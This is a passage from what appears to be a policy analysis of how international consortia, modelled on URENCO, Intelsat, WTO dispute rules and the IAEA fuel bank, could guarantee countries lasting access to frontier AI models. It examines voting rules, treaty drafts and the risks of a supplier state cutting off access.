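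A state that gives up its own AI programme should therefore ask to become a partner, or at least find out which partners could stop its supply. Joint ownership also has to last. By 2013 the British government and the two German power companies that own Germany's third wanted to sell their URENCO shares, and the Dutch were willing to sell on conditions. They wanted the three governments to keep the power to overrule new owners, and the other sellers warned that this would deter buyers. In 2026 each country still held a third.

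### From enriched uranium to AI

| URENCO | AI consortium | What is similar | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant | Data centre | It is expensive and hard to move, and the host state can seize it | Its equipment falls behind within a few years |
| Centrifuges | Chips and training methods | A stolen design can be worth more than a stolen machine | URENCO part-owns its centrifuge maker, while a consortium would have to buy its chips |
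| Enriched uranium | Inference | Users consume it and need a continuing supply | They can't store computing time |
| Enriched uranium | Weights | A central plant can produce them for every member | Users don't consume them and can copy them |

The most serious difference between uranium and model weights is that weights can be copied. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and sending a tonne from Almelo to Brazil leaves a tonne less in Almelo. If a member of an AI consortium passes a copy of the weights to an outsider, nothing is missing from its own stock. The consortium's veto over exports therefore depends largely on the member's honesty and whatever protection the chips provide.

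The consortium therefore has to choose between giving its members the weights, which it can't take back, and giving them only inference, which the host state or the managers can cut off. URENCO's partners never faced this choice, because a delivery of reactor fuel can't be copied and doesn't reveal how to build a centrifuge.

### A partnership of mid-sized economies

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computing capacity, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The members would pool what they need to train a model, then use the model in their own countries. A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Like the cost of writing a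 book, the cost of training doesn't depend on the number of users, so sharing it saves every member money.

The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members. Its managers would have considerable freedom to act under the members' oversight. Members could contribute money, computing capacity, data or staff and receive access in proportion to their contributions. Precedents include Airbus, the particle physics laboratory CERN and the satellite organisation Intelsat. Abecassis and colleagues let the founders decide whether members license the models, use them through a central body, or release them openly.

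The proposal promises members "guaranteed, cheap access" and suggests that outsiders would benefit too. The reasoning is that a single state can easily restrict its technology, but a group with differing interests would find it harder to maintain a complete ban. URENCO's treatment of Brazil suggests that the effect of differing interests depends on the voting rule. If exports need every member's consent, differing interests make a refusal more likely. The argument is stronger if supply continues unless the members agree to stop it.

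The starting position is weak. By the blueprint's count, in October 2025 the United States had computing capacity equal to 1,079,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000, about a fourteenth of the American figure. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each by 2027. If all five open on time, they will have at least half a million chips, a little under half of the American total for October 2025, although that total has also been growing. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate Europe's working AI capacity in 2026 at about a tenth of America's. They contributed to the blueprint and still support a partnership, but they expect a substantial gap until at least 2030.

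Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure includes people who left their home countries for American companies, so it is the number of researchers the partnership might try to recruit, not the number it could expect to join.

### An allied project led by the United States

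Belfield proposes that American companies and allied governments join in one project to build the largest computing clusters and train frontier models on them. The allies would share the cost and contribute chip-making equipment, researchers and energy. His closest model is the F-35 programme, in which each partner's level of access depends on its contribution. The project would start with a trial and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, since existing customers would already have claimed the current generation.

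After training a model, the project could run it centrally for every member. It could also send the weights securely to licensed organisations in each country, either companies or public agencies, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares sending out the weights to a central enrichment plant shipping reactor fuel to power stations. An international agency would monitor the licensed organisations to make sure they didn't pass on the weights or train dangerous abilities into the model.

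The allies would have much less power than URENCO's partners. Belfield thinks formal voting could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects the United States to make decisions after informing or consulting the others. The main clusters would be in the United States. Allies could complain or leave, and he hopes the need to keep them would restrain the United States. A licensed organisation with its own copy of a model could keep running it after a dispute, but the United States could withhold new versions and probably new chips.

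Belfield ranks an allied project above a private or purely national one for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last for feasibility. Washington might well prefer to keep the best models for itself. Belfield points out that the allies have leverage, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control essential stages of chip production. They could threaten to build a joint project without the United States, but East Asian governments that depend on American military protection would find that threat hard to carry out.

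### Cost and speed

The blueprint projects that the cost of the most expensive computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, and that of the most expensive training run from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion. The European Union's commitments of more than €20 billion would pay for roughly one leading cluster at the 2028 price, but leading companies may build several clusters and do several training runs a year. The blueprint warns that its projection method has significant limitations, and other forecasts are much higher.

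Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. A partnership could concentrate on new methods and on reliability, which hospitals and governments may value more than the highest test scores. That is a reasonable plan for building a useful model, but it does not guarantee a frontier one. The stronger reply is that even a partial failure would leave members with data centres and trained engineers, so they could at least run an open-weight model at home after a foreign cutoff.

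Speed may be a harder problem than money. Under the Treaty of Almelo, a partner that wants to start new commercial research on centrifuges must first offer it to the joint company and wait up to four months for an answer. In that time, a new AI model can lose its lead over free models. The blueprint proposes giving managers more freedom to avoid long searches for consensus. The members could require unanimity for only a few questions, such as who may join, and let the managers decide what to train. Strict security would slow the work further. Belfield notes that intrusive vetting and sealed offices would make it harder to recruit researchers, but Khan's theft is a good reason to include them.

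### Training one model in several countries

Europe's computing capacity is spread over many sites, and none has enough electricity for the largest training runs. Distributed training is meant to solve this by having data centres in different places work on the same model. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results and adjust the weights after every batch of data, and they exchange so much data that they need very fast connections. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many batches before the sites combine their changes.

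The saving can be large. For a model with a trillion parameters, each site might have to send two terabytes at every exchange, which takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange data after every step, the chips spend 94 percent of the time waiting. Exchanging data only after every 500 steps cuts this to 3 percent, but the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the training less effective.

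In 2024, Belfield was sceptical about training a model across several sites. He cited an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way, and warned that several sites would be harder to secure and monitor than one. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey are more hopeful. They cite a RAND report, co-written by one of them, that found rapid progress since 2023 and concluded that data centres in different countries can now share a training run. But they acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the newest methods at the scale of the largest frontier models. France's supercomputing agency, GENCI, and the University of Bristol are working on a related approach that lets each country keep its data within its borders.

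Distributed training would also change the balance of power among the partners. When every site trains a complete copy of the model, each host state has a recent version of the weights on its territory. The other partners would find it hard to cut that state off from the model, even if they stopped cooperating. The state could also copy the weights before anyone had agreed to release them, and a thief could target the least secure site.

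### Chips from outside the consortium

None of this gives the partnership its own supply of chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that, in practice, sufficient computing power requires American chips, and that their plans for Europe assume continued access to them. Making chips at home would need a large separate investment. Washington could therefore hold back a consortium it didn't belong to by refusing export licences.

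Under an export ban, the members' existing chips would keep running unless they needed regular approval from their maker, but the members would be unable to train competitive new models. A promise of lasting access to frontier AI would therefore still depend on the United States.

One possible remedy follows the Treaty of Cardiff. The members could ask Washington and the chip makers for a similar entitlement to buy as many chips as they certify they need, in return for inspections and limits on military use. France did more than ask URENCO's partners, since Areva bought half of the centrifuge maker. An AI consortium's best equivalent would be to include the countries that make chips and chip-making machines, so that refusing to supply it would also hurt the United States.

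## Intelsat and the promise of access without discrimination

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, promised non-members much more than URENCO did. From 1973 its treaty required it to offer service to every part of the world and to charge members and non-members the same rates. Its members privatised it in 2001. William MacAskill, whose plan for splitting model weights among nine states was discussed earlier, uses Intelsat as his template for sharing advanced AI.

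### Members as owners and customers

The United States, European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in August 1964. Two interim agreements set out its rules (reprinted in UK Treaty Series, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). Each government either invested and voted directly or named a telecommunications body, such as its post office, to do so. The United States named the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which also managed the satellites for all the members. COMSAT (1978) described itself as a privately owned corporation carrying out a mandate from a 1962 act of Congress. The US president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

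The members jointly owned the satellites and the equipment that tracked and controlled them. Each paid a share of the building costs, which the founders estimated at $200 million, and had votes in proportion to that share. The founders based the shares on expected use, estimated from telephone traffic. After 1973 the shares followed each member's actual use.

Users paid a charge for each unit of capacity. It covered running costs, the gradual repayment of building costs, and a return on capital. Intelsat returned the last two parts to its members in proportion to their shares. Suppose the charges bring in $40 million a year, of which $30 million is for repayment and return. A member with 2 percent of the shares and 2 percent of the traffic pays $800,000 and gets $600,000 back, while a user with the same traffic but no shares gets nothing back.

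Members could own and operate the earth stations that linked their telephone networks to the satellites, although Intelsat had to approve each station first. They also received technical information. They could use the results of Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but normally only to make equipment for the joint satellites. Rockets were excluded altogether. These terms were narrower than the free access to all inventions and data that MacAskill and Hadshar describe in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

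### Who could claim equal access

Under its permanent treaty, signed in 1971, Intelsat's prime objective was to make public telecommunications "available on a non-discriminatory basis to all areas of the world" (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). For each type of use, it had to charge all applicants the same rate, including telecommunications companies in countries that had not joined.

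Members had much better ways to enforce the promise than outsiders did. A member government could complain to the Assembly of Parties, where each state had one vote. It could also take a legal dispute with Intelsat or another member to binding arbitration, even if the other side objected. URENCO's partners, by contrast, could block arbitration on security grounds. An outside user could send a complaint through Intelsat's board to a meeting of the investors, but the investors could only express their views.

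A member could wait about 100 days for an arbitration tribunal to be formed. Under Annex C of the treaty (copy from the Aerospace Corporation, 2021), the respondents had 60 days to name an arbitrator. The two sides' arbitrators then had 30 days to agree on a third, and if they failed, a chairman had ten more days to choose one. By comparison, Anthropic's Fable 5 was available again in less than three weeks. Once formed, the tribunal could suggest temporary measures, and a ruling that an Intelsat body had exceeded its powers bound every member.

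The treaty also allowed the Assembly to expel a state only if it found that the state had broken its obligations and at least two-thirds of the states voting agreed, so a dispute with the United States was not enough on its own. An investor that failed to pay had three months before it lost its rights.

### From an American majority to a 40 percent cap

| | Interim agreements, from 1964 | Permanent treaty, from 1973 |
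|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61 percent at first, and always more than half | At most 40 percent |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points, or plus 8.5 for some after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes and at least four board members, or all board members but three |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Rival international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

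The first American share was 61.0 percent, according to the list attached to the 1964 agreement. Countries that joined later could receive at most 17 percent between them, and everyone else's share shrank in proportion. The American share could therefore fall only to about 50.6 percent, and no decision could pass without American votes. MacAskill and Hadshar give the first share as 60.1 percent and the floor as 50.5 percent, but 61.0 must be right, because the 19 shares on the list then add up to exactly 100.

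Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, charges and large contracts, also needed the support of allies with at least 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 percent between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches for the first satellites, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. With the original shares, the United States could then proceed with those three allies alone, so the Europeans could not block the system indefinitely.

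The list of fourteen covered general standards for earth stations, but not the decisions that matter most for guaranteed access, which were the approval of a particular station and the capacity allotted to it. Those decisions needed only a simple majority, so the United States could in theory have outvoted all the other members together, though they could have prevented a valid meeting by staying away. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

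The permanent treaty removed this danger by capping each board member's share of the votes at 40 percent and dividing any excess equally among the others. The United States could still block a two-thirds majority by itself, but the board could overrule it if all but three of its members voted to do so.

### Why members believed the promise

Ownership gave members a claim on the satellites that customers would not have had. At first the members held the satellites in common. From 1973 Intelsat owned them as a legal person, and each investor had a financial interest in proportion to its share. Neither COMSAT nor the American government could lawfully treat the network as American property.

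The 1964 agreement also scheduled its own renegotiation. It required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, then obliged the United States to convene a conference within three months. The new arrangements had to protect existing investments, admit any member of the International Telecommunication Union, and give every participant a chance to influence policy. European governments accepted a weak position in 1964 partly because everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink.

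The members had aimed to finish renegotiating by January 1970, but the new treaty did not take effect until February 1973. The old agreement stayed in force until then, so nobody's service lapsed. The delay favoured the United States, which, according to MacAskill and Hadshar, wanted the interim arrangements to last as long as possible.

Local earth stations gave other countries some power over the Americans. A satellite call from New York to Lagos needs a station at both ends, so cutting off Nigeria would also have stopped Americans from calling it. The United States needed foreign governments to build or permit stations, and it needed their votes to reserve radio frequencies in a body where each country had one vote.

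Washington also wanted as many members as possible. It was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it hoped that a shared network would win over developing countries. The promise seems to have appealed to governments with little reason to trust the United States. Libya joined in 1975 and China in 1977. In 1978, three years after the war with American-backed South Vietnam ended, communist Vietnam announced that it would keep its membership.

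This record is encouraging, but MacAskill and Hadshar's history mentions no American attempt to cut off a member, so it can't show how well the rules would have withstood one. Intelsat had its headquarters in Washington, and an American company ran its satellites until 1979. The US government could probably have interrupted the service if it had been willing to break the treaty.

The United States also controlled the rockets. In 1965 a presidential memorandum barred the launch of non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979, so France and Germany used an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite in 1974. An AI consortium that has to buy American chips would depend on the United States in much the same way.

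### Equal prices, competition and privatisation

Equal prices helped poorer countries but made Intelsat vulnerable to competition. Suppose busy routes carry 90 units of traffic at a cost of $1 each, and quiet routes carry 10 units at $5 each. A single price of $1.40 per unit covers all the costs. A rival then offers $1.20 on the busy routes. If Intelsat matches that price, it has to charge it everywhere and loses $20. If it doesn't, it loses the busy traffic and keeps the routes that cost the most.

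Intelsat faced growing competition over three decades. Members began using national satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and in 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988, and in the 1990s Intelsat lost much of its telephone business to cables. It had to cut its prices in rich countries and therefore in poor ones too. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, prices in poor countries would otherwise have been much higher.

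Poorer countries thus gained from competition that hardly existed on their own routes. But rich members now had other suppliers, and with the Cold War over, the United States had much less reason to court developing countries. In 1998 Intelsat transferred five satellites to New Skies, a Dutch company created to compete with it. Intelsat itself was fully privatised in 2001.

The promise to poorer states survived in a weaker form. Member governments kept a small intergovernmental organisation, ITSO, to supervise the new company's public-service duties, including service to poor and thinly connected countries. They adopted the treaty changes in November 2000, but Omnilex's *Accord relatif à l'Organisation internationale de télécommunications par satellites* (1973) shows that these took effect for Switzerland only in November 2004. The amended treaty still opens with the principle of worldwide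 access without discrimination. But the company owned the satellites, so governments could no longer vote on how to run them and could only hold the company to its obligations.

An AI consortium could lose its rich members in the same way. They would have less reason to pay for it once they could buy an equally good model elsewhere or run a free one. To guarantee access for poorer states, the consortium would therefore need to set money aside in advance or require members to keep paying after they leave.

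### The argument for an "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill and Hadshar apply this history to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. They argue that Intelsat proves governments can jointly build a technology with great commercial and strategic value. The United States could have built the network alone but gained more by sharing it, and its allies gained technology and a say in decisions.

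Speed is an important part of MacAskill and Hadshar's case. Congress passed the act that created COMSAT in August 1962, and the interim agreements followed two years later. The first satellite was in orbit by April 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969. They credit this pace to American urgency, the small number of negotiators and the decision to leave the hardest questions for later. Weighted voting made the arrangement acceptable to Washington. But the Americans had a great advantage in the talks, because the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system and realised they couldn't.

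A joint project can also change which technology gets built. MacAskill and Hadshar think that without Intelsat, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a network of medium-altitude satellites for rich countries. These needed much more expensive earth stations than geosynchronous satellites, which stay above the same part of the Earth. The US government chose geosynchronous satellites because it wanted a network that poorer countries could use. A joint AI project might similarly favour safe and widely useful systems.

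MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that AGI would have far greater military importance than communications satellites, and that governments have been less involved in developing it. They add that the United States depends more on its allies this time, especially for chips and the machines that make them. That gives the allies more bargaining power but could slow the talks. They consider Intelsat a promising model if there is to be a joint AGI project, but don't claim that such a project is desirable.

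### MacAskill's draft treaty

In his 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill tentatively concludes that such a project is desirable and drafts a treaty for it. The nine founding members would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Other countries, including China, could join. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

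| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent |
| The eight other founding members together | 15 percent |
| All countries in good standing | 10 percent, half of it divided equally and half by population |
| Later investors, including companies | 23 percent |

Members would vote in proportion to their shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, including whether to deploy models or release weights, which company to hire, what values to give the AI, and whether to exclude a country that wants to join. MacAskill's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but his draft treaty omits that condition.

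The omission could matter a lot, because companies and individuals can buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision alone. MacAskill may intend the American share to stay at 52 percent of the votes, but the treaty would need a clause to guarantee that.

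The split weights, the shared kill switches and the data centres outside the United States would still limit American power physically.

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they had not attacked its members or trained models using more than 10²⁷ computing operations without permission. Countries in good standing would receive restricted access to the project's models, part of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would be shut out of all AI-related trade.

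This is a poor guarantee for the countries that accept it. The draft lists influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips as extra benefits for members, so outsiders might get neither. A country that lost its good standing would have little left to rely on.

The draft also doesn't settle how a country would lose that standing. It makes the question a major decision, but doesn't say what happens if neither side has two-thirds of the votes. If a country keeps its standing until two-thirds vote against it, 52 percent is not enough to remove it. If the country needs two-thirds in favour every time, the United States can cut it off by voting no. Intelsat's rule was clearer, since a state remained a member until the Assembly voted to expel it.

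### What satellites and AI don't have in common

An Intelsat member could use the satellites for telephone calls for years without learning how to build one. Even with the complete design, it would have needed a factory and a rocket. Intelsat could therefore give its members wide access without giving them the means to leave. An AI project that hands out weights can't do that, because members can copy the weights.

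Members of an AI project also wouldn't depend on one another as Intelsat's members did. Each country that joined Intelsat made the satellite network more useful to the others, because they could then call it. Giving people in Kenya access to a model doesn't improve its answers for people in Canada. Cutting off Kenya would cost the project some income and perhaps free some chips for other members, so Kenya's main protection would have to come from the project's rules.

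Waiting for renegotiation would be much riskier too. MacAskill's treaty is also interim, to be replaced within five years of the arrival of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. European governments could safely wait in the 1960s because their technology was improving and a bad satellite agreement did not threaten their independence. An AGI might help its owners build better AI, so the leading state could be much stronger after five years. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States would then be less willing to give up later influence in return for early control. The other members should therefore ask for the first treaty to schedule later reductions in the American vote, so that they take effect without a new agreement.

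### Whether a joint project would spread the technology

Critics can object that an international project would put dangerous technology into more hands. MacAskill partly agrees and lists the larger number of participants as a disadvantage because it could make the project harder to secure. A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs is a precedent for this worry. MacAskill and Hadshar had earlier left open how a project could share useful abilities while restricting dangerous ones.

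Intelsat's history gives the objection some support. European members joined partly to get access to American technology, and within about two decades they had their own satellites, a launcher and a regional network that competed with Intelsat. But Europe had its own space research programme, so it is hard to say how much Intelsat contributed. Even Intelsat had trouble getting technical information from American military systems, because of export controls on arms.

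MacAskill and Hadshar's answer is to limit membership. The five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence could start the project, or a few founders could have full access to the technology while later members had less. MacAskill also argues that the weights would be easier to protect if the project had a monopoly on AGI, because fewer rival companies would hold models worth stealing. However, a thief who broke into the project would get the best model. One way he lists to persuade Washington to join is for other democracies to threaten to build their own AI and sell the weights to China. If that threat is credible, refusing to share could also spread the technology.

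The objection is much stronger against a project that gives every member the weights and training methods than against one that offers most members only inference. Limiting membership therefore makes the project safer mainly by leaving most countries with inference, the form of access that is easiest to cut off.

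## Rules that keep one state from blocking supply

Countries that receive only inference from a joint AI project depend on its voting rules, above all on what happens when its members fail to agree. If the members must vote to start supply, a failed vote leaves these countries with nothing. A treaty can protect them much better, without changing anybody's share of the votes, by having supply continue unless the members vote to stop it.

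### Five states and a threshold of 67

Suppose five states run a consortium. The largest, A, has 52 percent of the votes, the share that MacAskill's draft treaty gives the United States. The other four have 12 percent each, and a decision needs 67 percent.

If the members must vote to release a model to a recipient, A can block the release alone, because the other four have only 48 percent between them. A needs two other members to approve it, because it has only 64 percent with one and 76 percent with two.

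Now suppose that supply continues unless 67 percent vote to stop it. No member can stop it alone, and even A needs two others. But A can keep it going alone, since the other four together fall short of 67 percent. A recipient on good terms with A is therefore very safe. One that has quarrelled with A needs at least three of the other four members to vote against a cutoff, which may be hard for them if they rely on A for military protection or chips.

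The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by counting the groups to which it is critical, meaning those that reach 67 percent with its vote but fall short without it. Eleven groups can reach 67 percent: A with two others (six groups), with three others (four groups) or with all four (one group). A is critical to all eleven. A small member is critical only when it joins A and exactly one other, which happens in three groups. The counts for all five members add up to 11 + 4 × 3 = 23, so the index is 11/23 for A, about 48 percent, and 3/23 for each of the others, about 13 percent.

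The index is the same whether members vote to start supply or to stop it, so it doesn't measure how secure the recipient's access is. Five members can vote yes or no in 32 ways, and 11 of these pass the motion. If all 32 were equally likely, the recipient would have access 34 percent of the time when supply needs a vote to start, and 66 percent of the time when it needs a vote to stop. Governments don't vote at random, but the comparison shows how much the default matters.

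Other voting rules give these results for the same five states:

| Rule | Who can block supply that needs a vote to start | Who can end supply that needs a vote to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any one member | Only all five together |
| Simple majority, one vote per state | Any three members | Any three members |
| More than 50 percent of weighted votes | A alone | A alone |
| 67 percent of weighted votes | A alone, or any three others | A with any two others |
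| Double majority: 67 percent of weighted votes and four of the five states | A alone, or any two others | A with any three others |

Unanimity is the worst rule for a recipient when starting supply requires a vote, as Brazil found when it waited for URENCO's partners to agree, but the best when stopping supply requires one. A simple majority of weighted votes gives no protection against A in either case. Also requiring a majority of states makes it harder for A to cut off supply and lowers A's Banzhaf index from 11/23 (about 48 percent) to 5/17 (about 29 percent).

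A treaty can also release the model automatically, without a vote, after a listed event such as a 72-hour outage. Whoever certifies that the event has happened then holds the power. A 1974 oil-sharing agreement combines the two methods, since sharing starts after an official finding unless a large majority votes against it.

A favourable default can lapse if it has an expiry date. From 1998, the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, but they had to keep renewing the promise by consensus. The promise lapsed in March 2026 because they could not agree, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). If the promise had lasted until the members agreed to end it, the same disagreement would have kept it in force.

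### Reverse consensus in trade disputes

In ordinary consensus, a decision passes only if nobody objects, so a few states can hold up a large group. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* describes how, in February 2025, a handful of members blocked a request from 66 others to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the WTO's rules. In reverse consensus, an action goes ahead unless everyone agrees to stop it.

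The WTO uses reverse consensus to settle trade disputes. A panel, usually of three experts, hears a member's complaint and reports to the Dispute Settlement Body, where all members have a seat. Before the WTO opened in 1995, a country that lost a case could veto the report against it. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* removed that veto at three points:

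- The members must set up a panel no later than the second meeting at which the complaint is on the agenda, unless they agree by consensus not to.
- They must adopt the panel's report within 60 days, unless they agree by consensus to reject it or one side appeals.
- They must adopt the report on an appeal, unless they agree by consensus to reject it within 30 days.

The losing country can stop a ruling only by persuading every WTO member at the meeting, including the country that won. This part of the system still works. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 members considered Brazil's request for a panel on American duties. The United States can delay such a panel by one meeting at most.

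### How empty seats disabled the appeals

The same understanding left appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body under ordinary consensus, so a single objection can block one. The body has seven seats, and three of its members hear each appeal. Members serve four-year terms, which the Dispute Settlement Body can renew once, so if appointments stay blocked, the seats empty within a few years.

The United States accuses the WTO's Appellate Body of exceeding its mandate and has objected to every attempt to fill its seats. By December 2019 too few members remained to hear an appeal, and all seven seats are now vacant. In February 2026, Washington blocked a proposal to fill them, which 130 countries had backed (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). In April, American officials gave the same reason as before, that their fundamental concerns remained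 unresolved (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). On 25 September, the United States blocked the selection of members for the 100th time (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026).

The vacancies also weakened the reverse consensus on panel reports. Once a country appeals, the other members may not consider the report until the appeal is complete, which cannot happen while nobody can hear it. The losing country can therefore veto the report again, as it could before 1995. A WTO official quoted by Mail & Guardian counted 25 of these "appeals into the void", and the organisation recorded four in the past year. The United States made one in February, over a ruling on its tax credits, at the same meeting where it blocked the appointments.

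The WTO still settles many disputes, but its system now binds mainly the members willing to accept its rulings. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who heads the WTO, calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that members have brought 55 new cases despite the paralysis. Many losers choose not to appeal, and since 2020 a group including China, Brazil and the European Union has had its own arrangement for hearing appeals. But in *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), the European Union complains that since 11 December 2019 the WTO has no longer guaranteed access to binding rulings with a right of appeal. This is a problem for an access guarantee, which has to work against a state that is determined to resist.

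An AI consortium would have to keep any one state from blocking the decisions on which supply depends, including appointments and budgets. Judges could stay in office until their successors arrive, and an outside authority could fill seats that the members leave empty. Rulings should also take effect while an appeal is pending, so that the supplier gains nothing by appealing to a court that has no judges.

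Under reverse consensus, a recipient that is a member and can vote on its own case can block any attempt to stop its supply, whatever it does with the model. Excluding the recipient from the vote removes that veto, but one loyal ally can still keep the supply going.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

Governments can also consent to supply before anyone knows which country will need it. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, has done this for reactor fuel. Its 35-state Board of Governors approved a fuel bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions (Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*). The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, owned by the IAEA, at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The agency says this is enough to power a large city for three years.

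The IAEA's Board set the conditions for releasing fuel in advance, and the agency's Director General decides whether a request meets them. A country qualifies only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel anywhere else. It must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement in force. The agency must have reported no diversion of the country's declared nuclear material in its latest annual report, and the Board must not be considering any question about inspections there. The country pays the full cost of replacing the fuel.

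Rautenbach, then the agency's legal adviser, explained in *Roles of the Agency* that if the Board judged each request, the political quarrel that had interrupted the supply could also influence the release. An official who applies the same fixed criteria to every state can concentrate on the facts. Rautenbach added that under the agency's founding statute, a state that gives it material can't reserve that material for a particular project, so a donor can't use its gift to favour friendly states.

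Some political decisions remain. The Board can make a country ineligible by opening a question about its inspections, even if it never votes on the fuel. The Director General also has to judge whether the country could have bought fuel elsewhere. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's inspections department, doubted in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* that the office could do this. An earlier draft would have required the Director General to decide whether a disruption had commercial or technical causes. Goldschmidt objected that the agency doesn't know what fuel contracts contain and that arbitrators can take years to settle such questions. The final wording, "exceptional circumstances", is easier to apply but gives the Director General more discretion.

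Goldschmidt also thought the criteria too lenient, because a country could meet them for its declared material while hiding other material. An AI guarantee that checked only declared data centres would have the same weakness. However, stricter criteria would require more judgement, which would allow more political influence over decisions.

In World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* in 2010, John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, noted that nobody had explained why governments that had refused fuel to a law-abiding country would then supply it through the IAEA. The bank partly resolves this, because the agency already owns the uranium and doesn't need those governments to provide it. Whether the agency would release the fuel against their wishes is unknown. The plant's operator said that nobody had requested any since the bank opened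 in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*.

### Britain's promise not to revoke an export licence

In the IAEA's *Communication datée du 30 mai 2007 reçue de la mission permanente* (2007), Britain proposed a guarantee that needs no stockpile. Supplier states would consent to exports in advance, and the agency would decide whether a country had met the conditions. Britain first called this an "enrichment bond", although it involved no deposit of money.

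A later version includes a model treaty between the supplier state, the recipient and the agency, printed in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011). The parties attach the export licence to the treaty before any dispute arises. The supplier state must issue the licence promptly once the Director General confirms that the recipient belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and meets the inspection conditions. The state may not then revoke or suspend the licence unless its international obligations or published export standards require it to.

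The supplier state still decides what its standards require, and the model treaty doesn't stop it from publishing new ones. In the 2007 version, the agency would have made the final decision on whether the conditions for export were met, but in the 2011 version it only confirms that the recipient is eligible. If it can't confirm that, the licence is suspended automatically, and the supplier may ask for its fuel back.

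The treaty lasts at most three years. When it expires, the recipient's promises about how it will use the fuel continue, but the supplier's promise not to interrupt supply ends. The parties settle disputes by negotiation unless they all agree on another method, so a recipient can't force the supplier into arbitration.

A similar treaty for AI would still have helped in June 2026. Washington would have had to identify a published standard that required it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and none was visible. But unless the treaty excluded the American rules that allow revocation without notice, officials could cite those rules as their published standard and do what they did in June.

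### When the state with the machines disobeys

A voting rule can make a cutoff unlawful but can't prevent one. If A hosts all the consortium's data centres, it can close them without any other member's vote. If A is the home state of the company that runs them, it can order the company's staff, who may face prosecution if they refuse, to disobey the consortium. A treaty might forbid such an order, but in American courts a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. A member that loses a vote can also leave and keep whatever is on its territory.

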